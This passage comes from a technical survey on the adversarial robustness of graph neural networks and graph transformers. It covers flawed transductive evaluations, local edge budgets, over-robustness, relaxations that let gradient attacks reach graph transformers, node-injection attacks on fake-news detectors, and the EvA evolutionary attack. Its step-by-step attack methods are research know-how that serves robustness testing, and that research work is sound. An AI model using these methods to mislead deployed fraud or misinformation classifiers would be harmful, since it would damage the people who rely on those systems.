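$\tilde f$ is not a useful defense, because it also ignores every genuine change to the graph. If a new paper appears with its citations, the stored matrix has no row for it. If the graph never changes after training, the defender can keep the predictions made on the clean graph and does not need a robust GNN. Gosch and colleagues conclude that robustness to evasion matters mainly where the graph also changes for legitimate reasons.

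Weak attacks made GNNGuard and SVD-GCN look robust, but even a perfect adaptive attack would fail against $\tilde f$. A transductive test can still show that a model is vulnerable, because a damaging perturbation is damaging in any setting, but it can't distinguish a robust model from one that has memorized the clean graph. Poisoning tests avoid this flaw because the defender never sees the clean graph.

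### How self-training leaks the answers

A GNN can behave like $\tilde f$ without a stored matrix. In transductive self-training, one model predicts pseudo-labels for all the unlabeled nodes on the clean graph, including the test nodes, and a second model learns to reproduce them. If the second model also trains on attacked graphs, it learns to give each test node its clean prediction whatever the edges look like, most easily by memorizing which features go with which pseudo-label.

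GNNs have the capacity to memorize their training labels. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) reports that a two-layer GCN with only 16 hidden units reached nearly 100% training accuracy on Cora when all the labels were random.

To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with neither, with each alone, and with both. Self-training accounted for most of the gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other architectures, on Citeseer, and with training budgets of 5% and 10%.

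They then deliberately produced near-perfect robustness. They used pseudo-labels to train GPRGNN, a GNN that can learn how much to rely on the edges, against an attacker who could add or remove as many edges as the graph originally had. Its accuracy on Cora was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack with the same budget. The most damaging of the four attacks tested reduced it to 80.6%. On Cora-ML and Citeseer, no attack lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

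An attacker with that budget could delete every edge in the graph, so the model's accuracy can't come from the edges. Ordinary learning on the features can't explain all of it either, since a GCN that ignored the edges reached only 62.1% on Cora in the ProGNN experiments. The remaining 20 points must come largely from memorized pseudo-labels.

All eight earlier papers on adversarial training that Gosch and colleagues list used the transductive setting. Some researchers have since switched. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran the main tests of their search attack in the inductive setting to avoid testing on the training graph.

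### Testing on nodes the model has never seen

Gosch and colleagues corrected the evaluation by removing the validation and test nodes from the training graph. They used 20 labeled nodes per class for training and another 20 for validation, and set aside 10% of all nodes for testing. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels. Self-training is harmless in this setup because the test nodes never receive pseudo-labels.

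During training, the attacker had a budget of 20% and took 20 gradient steps per weight update. The final attacks ran for at least 400 steps on the trained model itself. The next table shows percent accuracy on Cora-ML after PR-BCD attacks with a budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges. APPNP averages over larger neighborhoods with fixed weights, while GAT, ChebNetII and GPRGNN learn some of their weights.

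| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.0 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| APPNP | 42.3 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| GAT | 33.1 | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| ChebNetII | 44.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| GPRGNN | 46.6 | 54.9 | 69.0 |
| Soft Median | 55.4 | – | – |

Adversarial training adds less than a point beyond self-training for the GCN and APPNP, but 14 points for GPRGNN, which then clearly beats the Soft Median. GPRGNN's clean accuracy was 82.5%, the same as an ordinary GCN's. The averages come from only three random splits, with standard errors of up to five points, so the smaller differences mean little. The comparison also favors GPRGNN somewhat because the Soft Median had no self-training.

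Adversarial training also helped on Squirrel, a Wikipedia graph. With 25% of the edges changed, the adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 28.9% accuracy, compared with 15.3% after ordinary training and 6.9% for a GCN. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 40.4% to 38.4%.

The results on ogbn-arxiv were much weaker. After training with a PR-BCD budget of 5%, GPRGNN had 44.4% accuracy under a 10% PR-BCD attack, compared with 50.3% after ordinary training. Every training node in this graph has a label, so the models could not benefit from self-training. Gosch and colleagues report a gain with LR-BCD, a more restricted attack. After training with a budget of 10%, it took twice as many flips to push the model's accuracy below an MLP's. But the evidence for adversarial training on large graphs remains thin. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still described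 the use of adversarial training as largely confined to specific datasets and types of GNN.

All these accuracies are upper bounds because a stronger attack could lower them. The search attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues later did more damage than PR-BCD to an adversarially trained GCN. Certificates don't depend on the strength of an attack. Gosch and colleagues used one that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph, takes a majority vote, and calculates how far a few flips could shift the vote. On Citeseer, 1.7% of nodes were correctly classified and certified against three added edges with the GCN, compared with 62.0% with the Soft Median and 70.7% with GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD.

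However, this certificate favors models that make little use of the edges, because the random copies lose 60% of the real edges and gain each missing edge with a probability of 1%, which adds about 21 random neighbors per node on Citeseer. An MLP ignores the edges, so the method would certify it against any number of edge flips.

### What the learned weights show

GPRGNN first computes a table $H$ of class scores from the node features with an MLP. It then combines averages over neighborhoods of different sizes:

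$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat A^kH$$

$\hat A$ is the GCN's normalized adjacency matrix, and training sets the weights $\gamma_k$, which researchers call learnable graph diffusion. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model is an MLP. ChebNetII also learns its weights but uses a different set of polynomials.

The three-paper example shows why this flexibility helps. The averaging step gave paper 1 a margin of 1.5 on the clean graph and −0.48 after the attack. Paper 1's own feature value is 1, so a model with $\gamma_0=0.7$ and $\gamma_1=0.3$ has a margin of 1.15 before the attack and 0.56 after it, and the attack fails. A GCN's formula fixes the relative weights of a node and its neighbors, so adversarial training can only change how the GCN transforms the features.

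The learned weights also show how GPRGNN becomes robust. After training with PR-BCD, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ are large, $\gamma_4$ is smaller, and the weights for odd numbers of steps are close to zero. Two steps can lead from a node to its neighbor and back, so the even terms carry much of the node's own information. Earlier research found similar weights on graphs whose edges carry no useful information.

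The model has thus learned to rely less on the edges. It still seems to use them somewhat, because its clean accuracy on Cora-ML is far above the 65.0% that Hou and colleagues measured for an MLP in a different setup. But its accuracy under the 25% attack is 69.0%, only slightly better than the MLP's.

Gosch and colleagues see this as a sign that the attacker in training was too powerful. If an attacker can completely rewire a node's neighborhood, ignoring the neighborhood is the right response.

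### A budget for every node

A global budget limits the total number of edge flips but not how many can hit the same node. On the larger version of Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 399 flips, while most nodes have fewer than three neighbors. An attacker can therefore replace all the neighbors of many nodes and still have flips left. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN with PR-BCD, many of the misclassified nodes had gained more edges than they originally had neighbors.

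They therefore gave every node a local budget of half its number of neighbors, rounded down, in addition to the global budget. A flip counts against the local budgets of both nodes it touches. This is quite strict, since a node with two or three neighbors can take only one flip, and a node with one neighbor can take none, so an attacker can reach it only indirectly.

PR-BCD can't enforce these limits because its projection subtracts the same number from every candidate. Finding the nearest point that satisfies thousands of local limits at once is a hard problem. Gosch and colleagues replaced the projection with a greedy rule and called the result locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD). It works as follows:

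1. Draw a random block of node pairs and take a gradient step on their flip values, as in PR-BCD.
2. Sort the flips by value, from highest to lowest, and clip the values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Go down the list. Keep a flip if its value fits into what remains of the global budget and of both nodes' local budgets, and subtract the value from all three. Otherwise, set the flip to zero.
4. Renew the block as in PR-BCD and repeat from the gradient step.
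5. After the last round, go down the list once more and count each flip as a whole edge. This produces a real graph that respects every budget, with no need for random sampling.

Suppose the global budget is 2, every node has a local budget of 1, and the flips A–B, A–C and D–E have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. PR-BCD subtracts about 0.07 from each, which leaves A–B and A–C as the two most probable flips, both at node A. LR-BCD keeps A–B, rejects A–C because only 0.1 of node A's local budget is left, and keeps D–E.

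The greedy rule itself doesn't seem to weaken the attack, since LR-BCD was about as effective as PR-BCD on Cora-ML when local budgets were unlimited. With the local limits and a global budget of 25%, LR-BCD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 48.5%, compared with 38.0% for PR-BCD.

Training with LR-BCD produced weights that still made use of the graph. On Citeseer, GPRGNN trained this way had a clean accuracy of 73.7% and kept 70.1% under a 25% LR-BCD attack, while a GCN fell from 72.0% to 45.3%. Training with LR-BCD did not always produce the most robust model, even against LR-BCD itself. On Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD did about two points better under a 25% LR-BCD attack, though these differences are within the margin of error. That the model learns to use the graph is therefore a stronger argument for local budgets than its accuracy under attack.

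Setting the limit at half a node's number of neighbors is also a judgment call. Gosch and colleagues found that this worked reasonably on most of their graphs, but they used a quarter on ogbn-arxiv and leave the choice to people who know the application. Ideally, the limit would be the number of edge flips a node can take before its correct label changes.

### When the correct answer changes

If a paper loses its citations to biology papers and gains several to physics papers, physics may now be the better label, and nobody can tell whether it is by looking at the graph.

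Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied this on synthetic graphs. They assigned 1,000 nodes to two classes at random and drew each node's features from a normal distribution around its class mean. They then joined pairs of nodes in the same class with probability $p=0.63\%$ and pairs in different classes with probability $q=0.15\%$, values that match Cora. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute the most likely class for a new node from its features and its neighbors' labels. They treated a perturbation as changing the correct answer if it changed this class.

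For a new node with features $x$, $n_1$ neighbors in class 1 and $n_0$ in class 0, the rules imply approximately

$$\log\frac{P(\text{class 1})}{P(\text{class 0})}\approx 2\mu^\top x+(n_1-n_0)\log\frac{p}{q}$$

where $\mu$ and $-\mu$ are the two class averages and the features have unit variance. Each neighbor counts for $\log 4.2\approx1.44$. When the class averages are a distance of 1 apart, a node's own features favor its true class by only 0.5 on average.

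A class 1 node with average features, three neighbors in class 1 and one in class 0 has a score of $0.5+2\cdot1.44\approx3.4$ in favor of class 1. Adding three edges to class 0 nodes subtracts 4.3, which makes class 0 more likely. A standard robustness test would still count a prediction of class 0 as an error.

The next table shows the percentage of targets whose correct answer changed when Gosch and colleagues connected each target to nodes of the other class. The column headings give the best accuracy achievable from the features alone.

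| New edges per target | 59% | 68% | 83% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| Number of neighbors | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 |
| Number of neighbors plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 |

The last row is the budget that Nettack's designers used in 2018. Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed local attacks up to twice as many flips as the target had neighbors. Some successes in such tests may therefore be cases where the model correctly followed a change in the data. Flipping even one edge changes the correct answer for some nodes, so no simple local budget completely removes the problem.

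A model can also make the opposite error, over-robustness, by keeping its old prediction after the correct answer has changed. If a model's prediction stays the same through ten flips but the correct answer stays the same through only seven, 30% of the measured robustness is over-robustness. For a GCN on the graphs where features alone give 59% accuracy, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness when the attacker added edges to the most similar nodes of the other class. With Nettack, a stronger attack, it made up 11.4%.

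Adversarial training with a large attack budget can encourage this behavior. The training loss uses the original labels, so whenever the attack changes a node's correct label, the model learns to give the wrong one. In principle, robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Gosch and colleagues prove that, for a newly added node, a model that always chooses the most likely class has the best possible accuracy and is neither over-robust nor vulnerable to perturbations that preserve the correct label.

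Over-robustness is another reason to use strong attacks. Under strong attacks, the ranking of models stayed the same whether or not the researchers accounted for changes in the correct answer, but it could change considerably under weak ones.

One remedy is label propagation, which spreads the training nodes' labels along the edges. An ordinary GNN uses the features of a node's neighbors but not their labels, although the best classifier in this setting relies on those labels. Adding label propagation to the GCN's predictions reduced the share of over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

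On real graphs, nobody knows the rules that generated the data, so researchers can't measure over-robustness directly. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues connected each target node to nodes of a single other class until a GCN's prediction for the target changed. For targets that began with one neighbor, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten such edges were added. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable of these predictions are over-robust, and that the GCN's vulnerability to attack comes from other nodes, whose predictions change after only a few edge flips.

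## Graph transformers: making discrete components differentiable

The models discussed so far all pass information along edges. A graph transformer lets every node use information from every other node, and it receives edge information indirectly, through extra inputs and adjusted attention weights. Many of these components are defined only for edges that are either present or absent, which blocks the usual gradient attacks, and nobody had published an adaptive attack on a graph transformer before 2024. Robustness research still concentrates on older architectures. For example, the four undefended models in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues are all message-passing GNNs.

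### Attention between all nodes

In each layer of a transformer, node $i$ computes a weighted average over all the nodes in the graph:

$$h_i'=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_v h_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}}$$

The score $w_{ij}$ is a learned measure of how relevant node $j$ is to node $i$ and depends only on the two nodes' current representations. $W_v$ is a matrix of learned weights. *Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026), a survey, likens this to a graph attention network in which an edge joins every pair of nodes.

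The formula contains no adjacency matrix. Müller, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Attending to Graph Transformers*, point out that a transformer without further information can't detect anything about a graph's structure except the number of nodes. Designers therefore add positional encodings (numbers that describe a node's place in the graph) or adjust the scores according to how two nodes are connected.

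Graphormer, introduced in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (Ying, Cai et al., 2021), learns a vector $z_d$ for every number of neighbors $d$ and adds it to the features of each node with $d$ neighbors. It also learns a number $b_s$ for every shortest-path distance $s$ and adds it to the attention score of each pair of nodes at that distance.

In the three-paper example, the features are 1, 2 and −4, and only papers 1 and 2 share an edge. Suppose all the scores start at zero, $W_v$ is 1, and Graphormer adds 2 for distances of 0 and 1 and −2 for pairs with no path between them. If we leave out the degree vectors, paper 1's attention weights are 0.495 for itself, 0.495 for paper 2 and 0.009 for paper 3. Paper 3 therefore has a slight influence even before the attack, and paper 1's margin is 1.45. An attacker who joins papers 1 and 3 makes all three weights equal,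 which lowers the margin to −0.33 and changes the prediction.

### Three principles for a relaxation

PGD and PR-BCD give each candidate edge a weight between 0 and 1. In a GCN, this weight scales a neighbor's contribution. But if a node in Graphormer has three neighbors and four candidate edges, each with weight 0.1, its degree is 3.4, and there is no vector $z_{3.4}$. Rounding the degree to 3 would let the model run, but small changes in the weights would not change the rounded degree, so the gradient through it would be zero.

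Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks*, solved this problem for three transformers. They extended the work to five in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2025). The only earlier paper they found on the subject had proposed a robust transformer and tested it with static poisoning attacks. Their method replaces each troublesome component with a continuous version during the attack, following three principles:

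1. On any graph with only whole edges, the relaxed model gives the same output as the real one.
2. Between such graphs, the output changes continuously with the edge weights. Isolated kinks are acceptable, as in the function $\max(0,x)$, which has no derivative at zero but causes no trouble in training.
3. The relaxed model doesn't need much more time or memory than the original.

The first principle keeps the attack from optimizing against a model that differs from the real one, and the second gives it a gradient to follow. The third matters because each attack in the study takes 125 gradient steps.

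### Degrees and shortest paths

For Graphormer's degree vectors, the relaxation draws a straight line between the two nearest whole degrees:

$$\tilde z_{3.4}=0.6\,z_3+0.4\,z_4$$

If the first entries of $z_3$ and $z_4$ are 0.5 and −0.5, the first entry of $\tilde z_{3.4}$ is 0.1. Raising any of the four candidate weights by 0.1 lowers this entry to 0, so the attack can now tell whether a higher degree would help.

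Distances need an extra step, because the model has to measure paths that include fractional edges. Foth and colleagues give an edge of weight $a$ the length $1/a$, so a whole edge has length 1 and a missing edge is infinitely long, as in the original graph. The relaxed model finds the shortest path using these lengths and interpolates between the learned numbers for the two nearest whole distances.

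Suppose two papers are four steps apart and the attacker tries a direct edge between them. With a weight of 0.1, the new edge has a length of 10, so the old path is still the shortest and the distance stays at 4. With a weight of 0.4, the edge has a length of 2.5, and the score uses the average of $b_2$ and $b_3$. At full weight, the distance is 1. This fits the intuition that an edge the attacker is unlikely to add should have little effect.

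However, the distance between these two papers gives no gradient for the new edge until its weight exceeds 0.25. For papers two steps apart, the threshold is 0.5. PR-BCD starts with all flips close to zero, so in a connected graph the distances initially provide a gradient only for deletions. For example, an existing edge with a flip probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.9 and a length of 1.11, which immediately changes the score between its two nodes. The initial gradient for adding an edge has to come from the degree vectors. A relaxation can therefore satisfy the second principle and still leave the attack without a gradient for many useful flips.

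### Random walks

GRIT, a 2023 transformer, represents the graph's structure with random-walk probabilities. The matrix $M=D^{-1}A$, where $D$ holds the node degrees, contains the probabilities of moving between nodes in one step, and its powers $M^2, M^3,\dots$ contain those for longer walks. GRIT adds each node's return probabilities to its features and uses the probabilities for pairs of nodes in the attention.

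GRIT's random-walk probabilities are still defined when edges are fractional. If a node has two neighbors and a candidate edge of weight 0.5, its degree is 2.5, so the walker goes to each neighbor with probability 0.4 and along the candidate edge with probability 0.2. GRIT's attention also uses the logarithm of one plus the degree, which is continuous. Of the five transformers, GRIT is the only one that an attacker can relax just by allowing fractional entries in the adjacency matrix.

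### Laplacian eigenvectors

The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) takes its positional encodings from the graph Laplacian,

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$$

Eigenvectors of $L$ with small eigenvalues change slowly from node to node, so they work as rough coordinates. SAN uses the 10 to 24 smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, depending on the dataset.

The Laplacian is continuous in the edge weights, but its eigenvectors are hard to differentiate, as in SVD-GCN. Foth and colleagues compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$ once, on the clean graph, then estimate how a perturbation $\delta L$ changes them. Each eigenvalue changes by about $u_i^\top\delta L\,u_i$. For the eigenvectors, they use the formula given earlier for SVD-GCN, with $\delta L$ in place of $dA$, and leave out pairs of equal eigenvalues.

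Both estimates are linear in $\delta L$, so the gradient is easy to compute, but they are reliable only for small perturbations and well-separated eigenvalues. If $u_j^\top\delta L\,u_i$ is 0.005 and the two eigenvalues differ by 0.2, the estimated shift of the eigenvector in the direction of $u_j$ is 0.025. If they differ by 0.01, the estimated shift is 0.5, half the eigenvector's length, which is too large for the estimate to be reliable. The relaxed SAN therefore satisfies the first principle exactly only on the clean graph.

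Repeated eigenvalues need separate treatment. For the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors. If we add a tiny number to one of the diagonal entries, only the two coordinate axes remain valid, so a program that had returned the diagonals would now return vectors turned by 45 degrees. Foth and colleagues avoid the jump by choosing, among the valid eigenvectors of the clean graph, those that the given perturbation would single out. They also tried differentiating the decomposition directly, after moving equal eigenvalues slightly apart. The two methods worked about equally well.

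They describe repeated eigenvalues as rare in practice, but this can't be true of the retweet trees in their experiments. If $r$ people retweet the same post and nobody retweets them, the Laplacian has the eigenvalue 1 at least $r-1$ times. The spectral relaxation is therefore harder on these trees than on a typical irregular graph.

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, used the same kind of estimate against OpenGraph, a model for many different graphs that builds its inputs from a singular value decomposition of the adjacency matrix. Ordinary projected gradient attacks had almost no effect because no gradient passes through the singular vectors. An attack based on the first-order formula changed a tenth of the edges and reduced accuracy by 15% of its original value, which is about five times the effect of random flips but still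 a modest drop. Kumar and Mishra attribute the remaining resistance to equal or nearly equal singular values rather than real robustness. When they perturbed OpenGraph's internal representation directly, the model collapsed under a perturbation 12% of the representation's size, while ordinary GNNs needed 48% to 70%.

### Attention limited to neighbors

SAN also uses one set of attention weights for pairs of nodes that share an edge and another for pairs that don't. A fractional edge belongs partly to both groups, so the relaxed model puts every pair in both and adds $\log A_{ij}$ to the attention scores in the first group and $\log(1-A_{ij})$ to those in the second. Adding $\log p$ to a score multiplies its share of the attention by $p$ before the shares are rescaled. An edge with a weight of 0.3 therefore counts for 0.3 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, and an edge with a weight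 of 1 drops out of the second group.

The two remaining models need few new approximations. *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (2022) introduced GPS, which combines a GNN with attention between all nodes in every layer. Like SAN, GPS uses Laplacian eigenvectors in its positional encodings, so the same approximation works. In the GNN part, the relaxed model multiplies each neighbor's influence by the edge weight. The attention between all nodes doesn't use the edges, so it needs no change.

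Polynormer has no positional encodings. Its first layers attend only to neighbors, as GAT does, and its last layers attend to all nodes. An attacker only has to add $\log A_{ij}$ to the attention scores in the first layers.

### Node injection

In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes, connects them to the graph, and usually invents their features. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024), for example, generates both features and edges for fake accounts to mislead a fraud detector. Foth and colleagues instead take existing nodes, with their real features, from other graphs in the dataset. This guarantees that the features are plausible, even when they summarize text that the attacker would otherwise have to write.

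All the candidates start as isolated nodes next to the target graph. The attack then adds edges as usual and drops any candidates that are still isolated at the end. Each block in PR-BCD contains only 1,000 possible edges, because the memory most transformers need grows with the square of the number of nodes.

A further relaxation has to deal with the new nodes themselves. In a transformer, every node attends to every other, so a candidate joined by an edge of weight 0.01 would suddenly get as much attention as a full member of the graph. Foth and colleagues estimate the probability $p_i$ that node $i$ belongs to the graph from the weights of its edges:

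$$p_i=1-\prod_{j}\big(1-A_{ij}\,p_j\big)$$

The calculation starts with all probabilities at 1 and repeats a few times. If a candidate node has edges of weight 0.3 and 0.5 to two nodes that certainly belong to the graph, its probability is $1-0.7\cdot0.5=0.65$. The relaxed model adds $\log p_j$ to every attention score for node $j$ and weights the node by $p_j$ when it combines all nodes into one prediction for the graph.

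### The tests

The tests covered three kinds of data. CLUSTER consists of randomly generated graphs with an average of 117 nodes in six clusters. One node per cluster is labeled, and the model must assign the other nodes to clusters. Reddit Threads contains small graphs, without node features, that link users who replied to one another. The model classifies each thread as a discussion or not. UPFD contains Twitter retweet trees for real and fake news stories. Its politifact part has 314 trees about politics, and its gossipcop part has 5,464 about celebrities.

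On UPFD, the attacker could add retweets by real accounts from other trees but could not alter the original tree, and the result had to be a tree. This is like someone taking over existing accounts and using them to share the story. On the other datasets, the attacker added and deleted edges. All were evasion attacks, and the test graphs were separate from the training graphs.

Foth and colleagues compared five types of attack:

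- a single random perturbation;
- a random search, which tries as many random perturbations as the gradient attack has model runs and keeps the worst;
- a transfer of PR-BCD perturbations computed on a GCN;
- transfers of perturbations computed on the other transformers;
- an adaptive PR-BCD attack on the relaxed transformer itself.

They also switched individual relaxations on and off. The next table gives the resulting percent accuracies for three models. The budget is 1% of the edges (about 20 flips) for CLUSTER and 10% for the retweet trees. In the rows marked "restricted", the attacker could not modify the edges of labeled nodes. The last column shows the most damaging combination of relaxations.

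| Model and data | No attack | Random search | Adaptive, all relaxations | Adaptive, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer, CLUSTER | 77.9 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| GRIT, CLUSTER | 79.0 | 69.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| SAN, CLUSTER | 76.1 | 65.7 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Graphormer, CLUSTER restricted | 77.9 | 70.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| GRIT, CLUSTER restricted | 79.0 | 72.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| SAN, CLUSTER restricted | 76.1 | 68.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
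| Graphormer, politifact | 92.0 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| GRIT, politifact | 98.0 | 76.0 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| SAN, politifact | 86.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| Graphormer, gossipcop | 98.0 | 61.5 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| GRIT, gossipcop | 84.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| SAN, gossipcop | 98.0 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 89.5 |

(GRIT's results for politifact and gossipcop may have been swapped in the paper. The other two models do much better on gossipcop without an attack, and politifact has only about 60 training graphs.)

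The most severe failures are on the retweet trees. An average gossipcop tree has 58 nodes, so a 10% budget allows five or six extra retweets. These reduced Graphormer's accuracy from 98% to 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Each test used only 50 graphs, so each graph accounts for two percentage points, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

This result depended on relaxing node membership. The attack left Graphormer at 53.5% without that relaxation. Once node membership was relaxed, also relaxing degree and distance made almost no difference.

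Using more relaxations did not always make the attack stronger. On CLUSTER, relaxing only the degree vectors left Graphormer at 46.8% accuracy, while relaxing the distances as well left it at 52.6%. In the restricted version, relaxing only the degree vectors barely helped, leaving accuracy at 68.5%, and nearly all of the attack's effect came from relaxing the distances. Each relaxation seems to lead the search toward different edges, so Foth and colleagues suggest trying them separately and keeping the strongest result. Their main experiments used all of them together, so some of the adaptive attacks there were weaker than they could have been.

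### Comparison with static attacks

On CLUSTER, the adaptive attacks were the strongest except at the smallest budgets, but transferred attacks also did well. Only one node in each of the six clusters has a label, and most of the adaptive flips affected the edges of these nodes. Every model depends on the labeled nodes, so a perturbation made for one model also harms the others. Some of the damage may not reflect a weakness in the model, because once a labeled node has lost its edges to its own cluster, the graph may no longer contain enough information to determine the cluster's label.

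The gap between adaptive and static attacks was larger on Reddit Threads and gossipcop. On Reddit Threads, random search had little effect at any budget, while adaptive attacks brought most models close to zero accuracy when they could change up to 80% of the edges. Such a budget can turn one thread into a completely different one, so the results at small budgets are more informative. On gossipcop, perturbations computed on other transformers did more harm than those computed on a GCN, and were sometimes the strongest attack. A static test of a transformer should therefore include another transformer as a surrogate.

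Foth and colleagues also attacked single nodes in CLUSTER and compared the adaptive attack with Nettack. When the attacker could change at most half as many edges as the target had neighbors, the adaptive attack was much stronger against every transformer. At larger budgets it remained stronger against GRIT and GPS, but Nettack did well against SAN and Polynormer.

SAN was the hardest model to assess. On Reddit Threads, the adaptive attack on SAN was weaker than the attack transferred from a GCN. On gossipcop, random search reduced SAN's accuracy to 87.5%, while the best gradient attack left it at 89.5%, which is a warning sign of a poor gradient. On politifact, the attack worked better with the spectral relaxation switched off. SAN's good scores on the retweet trees are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

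### Transformers against GNNs

No architecture was the most robust in every setting. At small budgets on CLUSTER, all five transformers stayed more accurate than the GCN and two versions of GAT, but they were also more accurate on the clean graphs. On Reddit Threads, the GCN and the transformers declined similarly. On the retweet trees, the GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, and SAN was the only transformer that was notably robust.

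Attention between all nodes may explain part of this, because it lets one new account influence every other node at once, while in a GCN that influence spreads only a few steps. SAN's settings fit this explanation. A parameter chosen during tuning limited attention between nodes that don't share an edge to 0.4% of the total on the gossipcop retweet trees and 1.4% on the politifact ones, so SAN behaved almost like a GNN there. Foth and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the weak gradient attacks on SAN could produce the same pattern.

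A simple defense against node injection deletes nodes whose features differ more from their neighbors' than those of any node in the training data. It would have deleted nothing from the attacked trees, because the injected accounts belonged to real users and most users in these trees resemble one another.

### Adversarial training

Foth and colleagues also trained transformers on attacked graphs. Running a full attack before every weight update would take too long, so they adapted a faster method from image classification. For each small batch, they take one PR-BCD step on each graph, sample a discrete graph from the resulting probabilities, and update the model's weights. They repeat this several times on the same batch, each time continuing from the previous perturbation. They make correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset to keep the total number of weight updates the same.

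Even this shortcut takes a lot of computation. The attack and the weight update each require a separate model run, and the program has to process the graphs in a batch one at a time. With 16 graphs per batch, training takes at least 32 times as many model runs as usual. Adversarial training also has to recompute the positional encodings for every new perturbation, while ordinary training computes them once in advance.

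*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* reports that this training substantially improved robustness. The models had never seen the test graphs, so they could not have memorized them. The result also extends the finding of Gosch and colleagues that adversarial training helps most when a model can learn how much to rely on the edges. Graphormer can learn to rely on them less by learning similar numbers for all distances. But ignoring the edges would not protect it from injected nodes, which take part in the attention regardless of their edges.

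The training attack and the adaptive test attack use the same relaxations, so part of the gain could again come from weights that make this attack fail without making the model more robust.

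## EvA: evolutionary search compared with gradient attacks

An attack that computes no gradients can help show whether a model is robust or merely hard to differentiate. Akhondzadeh and colleagues released one, EvA (evolutionary attack), in July 2025. It keeps a large collection of candidate perturbations, tests each on the real model, and recombines the best. EvA usually did more damage than the gradient-based PR-BCD run on the same model, so even an adaptive attack can overstate robustness if it relies on gradients.

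### Two flips that work only together

A gradient describes each flip separately, but the effect of one flip can depend on another.

Suppose paper 1 has feature value 1 and shares an edge with paper 2, which has value 0.9. Paper 3 has value 0.7 and no edges. The model is the one-layer GCN from the earlier examples, but the physics score is now 0.9 instead of zero. The attacker considers deleting the edge between papers 1 and 2 and adding one between papers 1 and 3. The attack loss in the table is the negative margin.

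| Change | Margin of paper 1 | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Delete edge 1–2 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Add edge 1–3 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Both | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Each flip alone lowers the loss, making the correct prediction safer, but together they cause an error. Either flip alone changes paper 1's number of neighbors, and therefore the weights in its average. Making both flips keeps that number the same but replaces one neighbor with a worse one. The gradient has the wrong sign for both flips, so PGD would push their probabilities to zero and never find the combination.

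Akhondzadeh and colleagues drew random pairs of flips that share a node in Cora ML and found several such reversals for each node. They don't report what fraction of all pairs behave this way, so the experiment can't show how much less damage gradient attacks do because of interactions between flips.

### How the search works

EvA is a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modeled on natural selection. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, and the length of the list is the budget. The standard version works as follows:

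1. Draw 1,024 random candidates. Every pair must include at least one of the nodes under attack.
2. Apply each candidate's flips to the clean graph, run the model, and record its accuracy on the attacked nodes. The lower the accuracy, the fitter the candidate.
3. Hold tournaments to choose parents. Each tournament picks two candidates at random and selects the fitter one.
4. Combine the parents by crossover, which cuts their lists at random places and joins alternating pieces. With a single cut in the middle, the lists (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h) produce (a, b, g, h). EvA makes 30 cuts.
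5. Mutate the new candidates by replacing each pair with a random one with a probability of 1%.
6. Keep the best old candidates, add the new ones, and return to step 2. Most of the experiments ran for 500 rounds.

The lists save a lot of memory. The 2,810-node version of Cora ML has 3.9 million possible edges, so a full table of flips for 1,024 candidates would have about four billion entries. The lists need fewer than 100,000 entries at a budget of 5%. They also enforce the budget automatically, though a list can contain the same pair twice, which wastes a flip.

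The "adaptive" and "targeted" mutation in step 5 requires each new pair to include an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly, because further changes around a misclassified node don't help the attack on that node. A misclassified node can still be the other end of the new edge, where it may help to mislead its new neighbor. This rule focuses the search but excludes some indirect attacks, such as adding an edge between two neighbors of an attacked node when neither neighbor is under attack.

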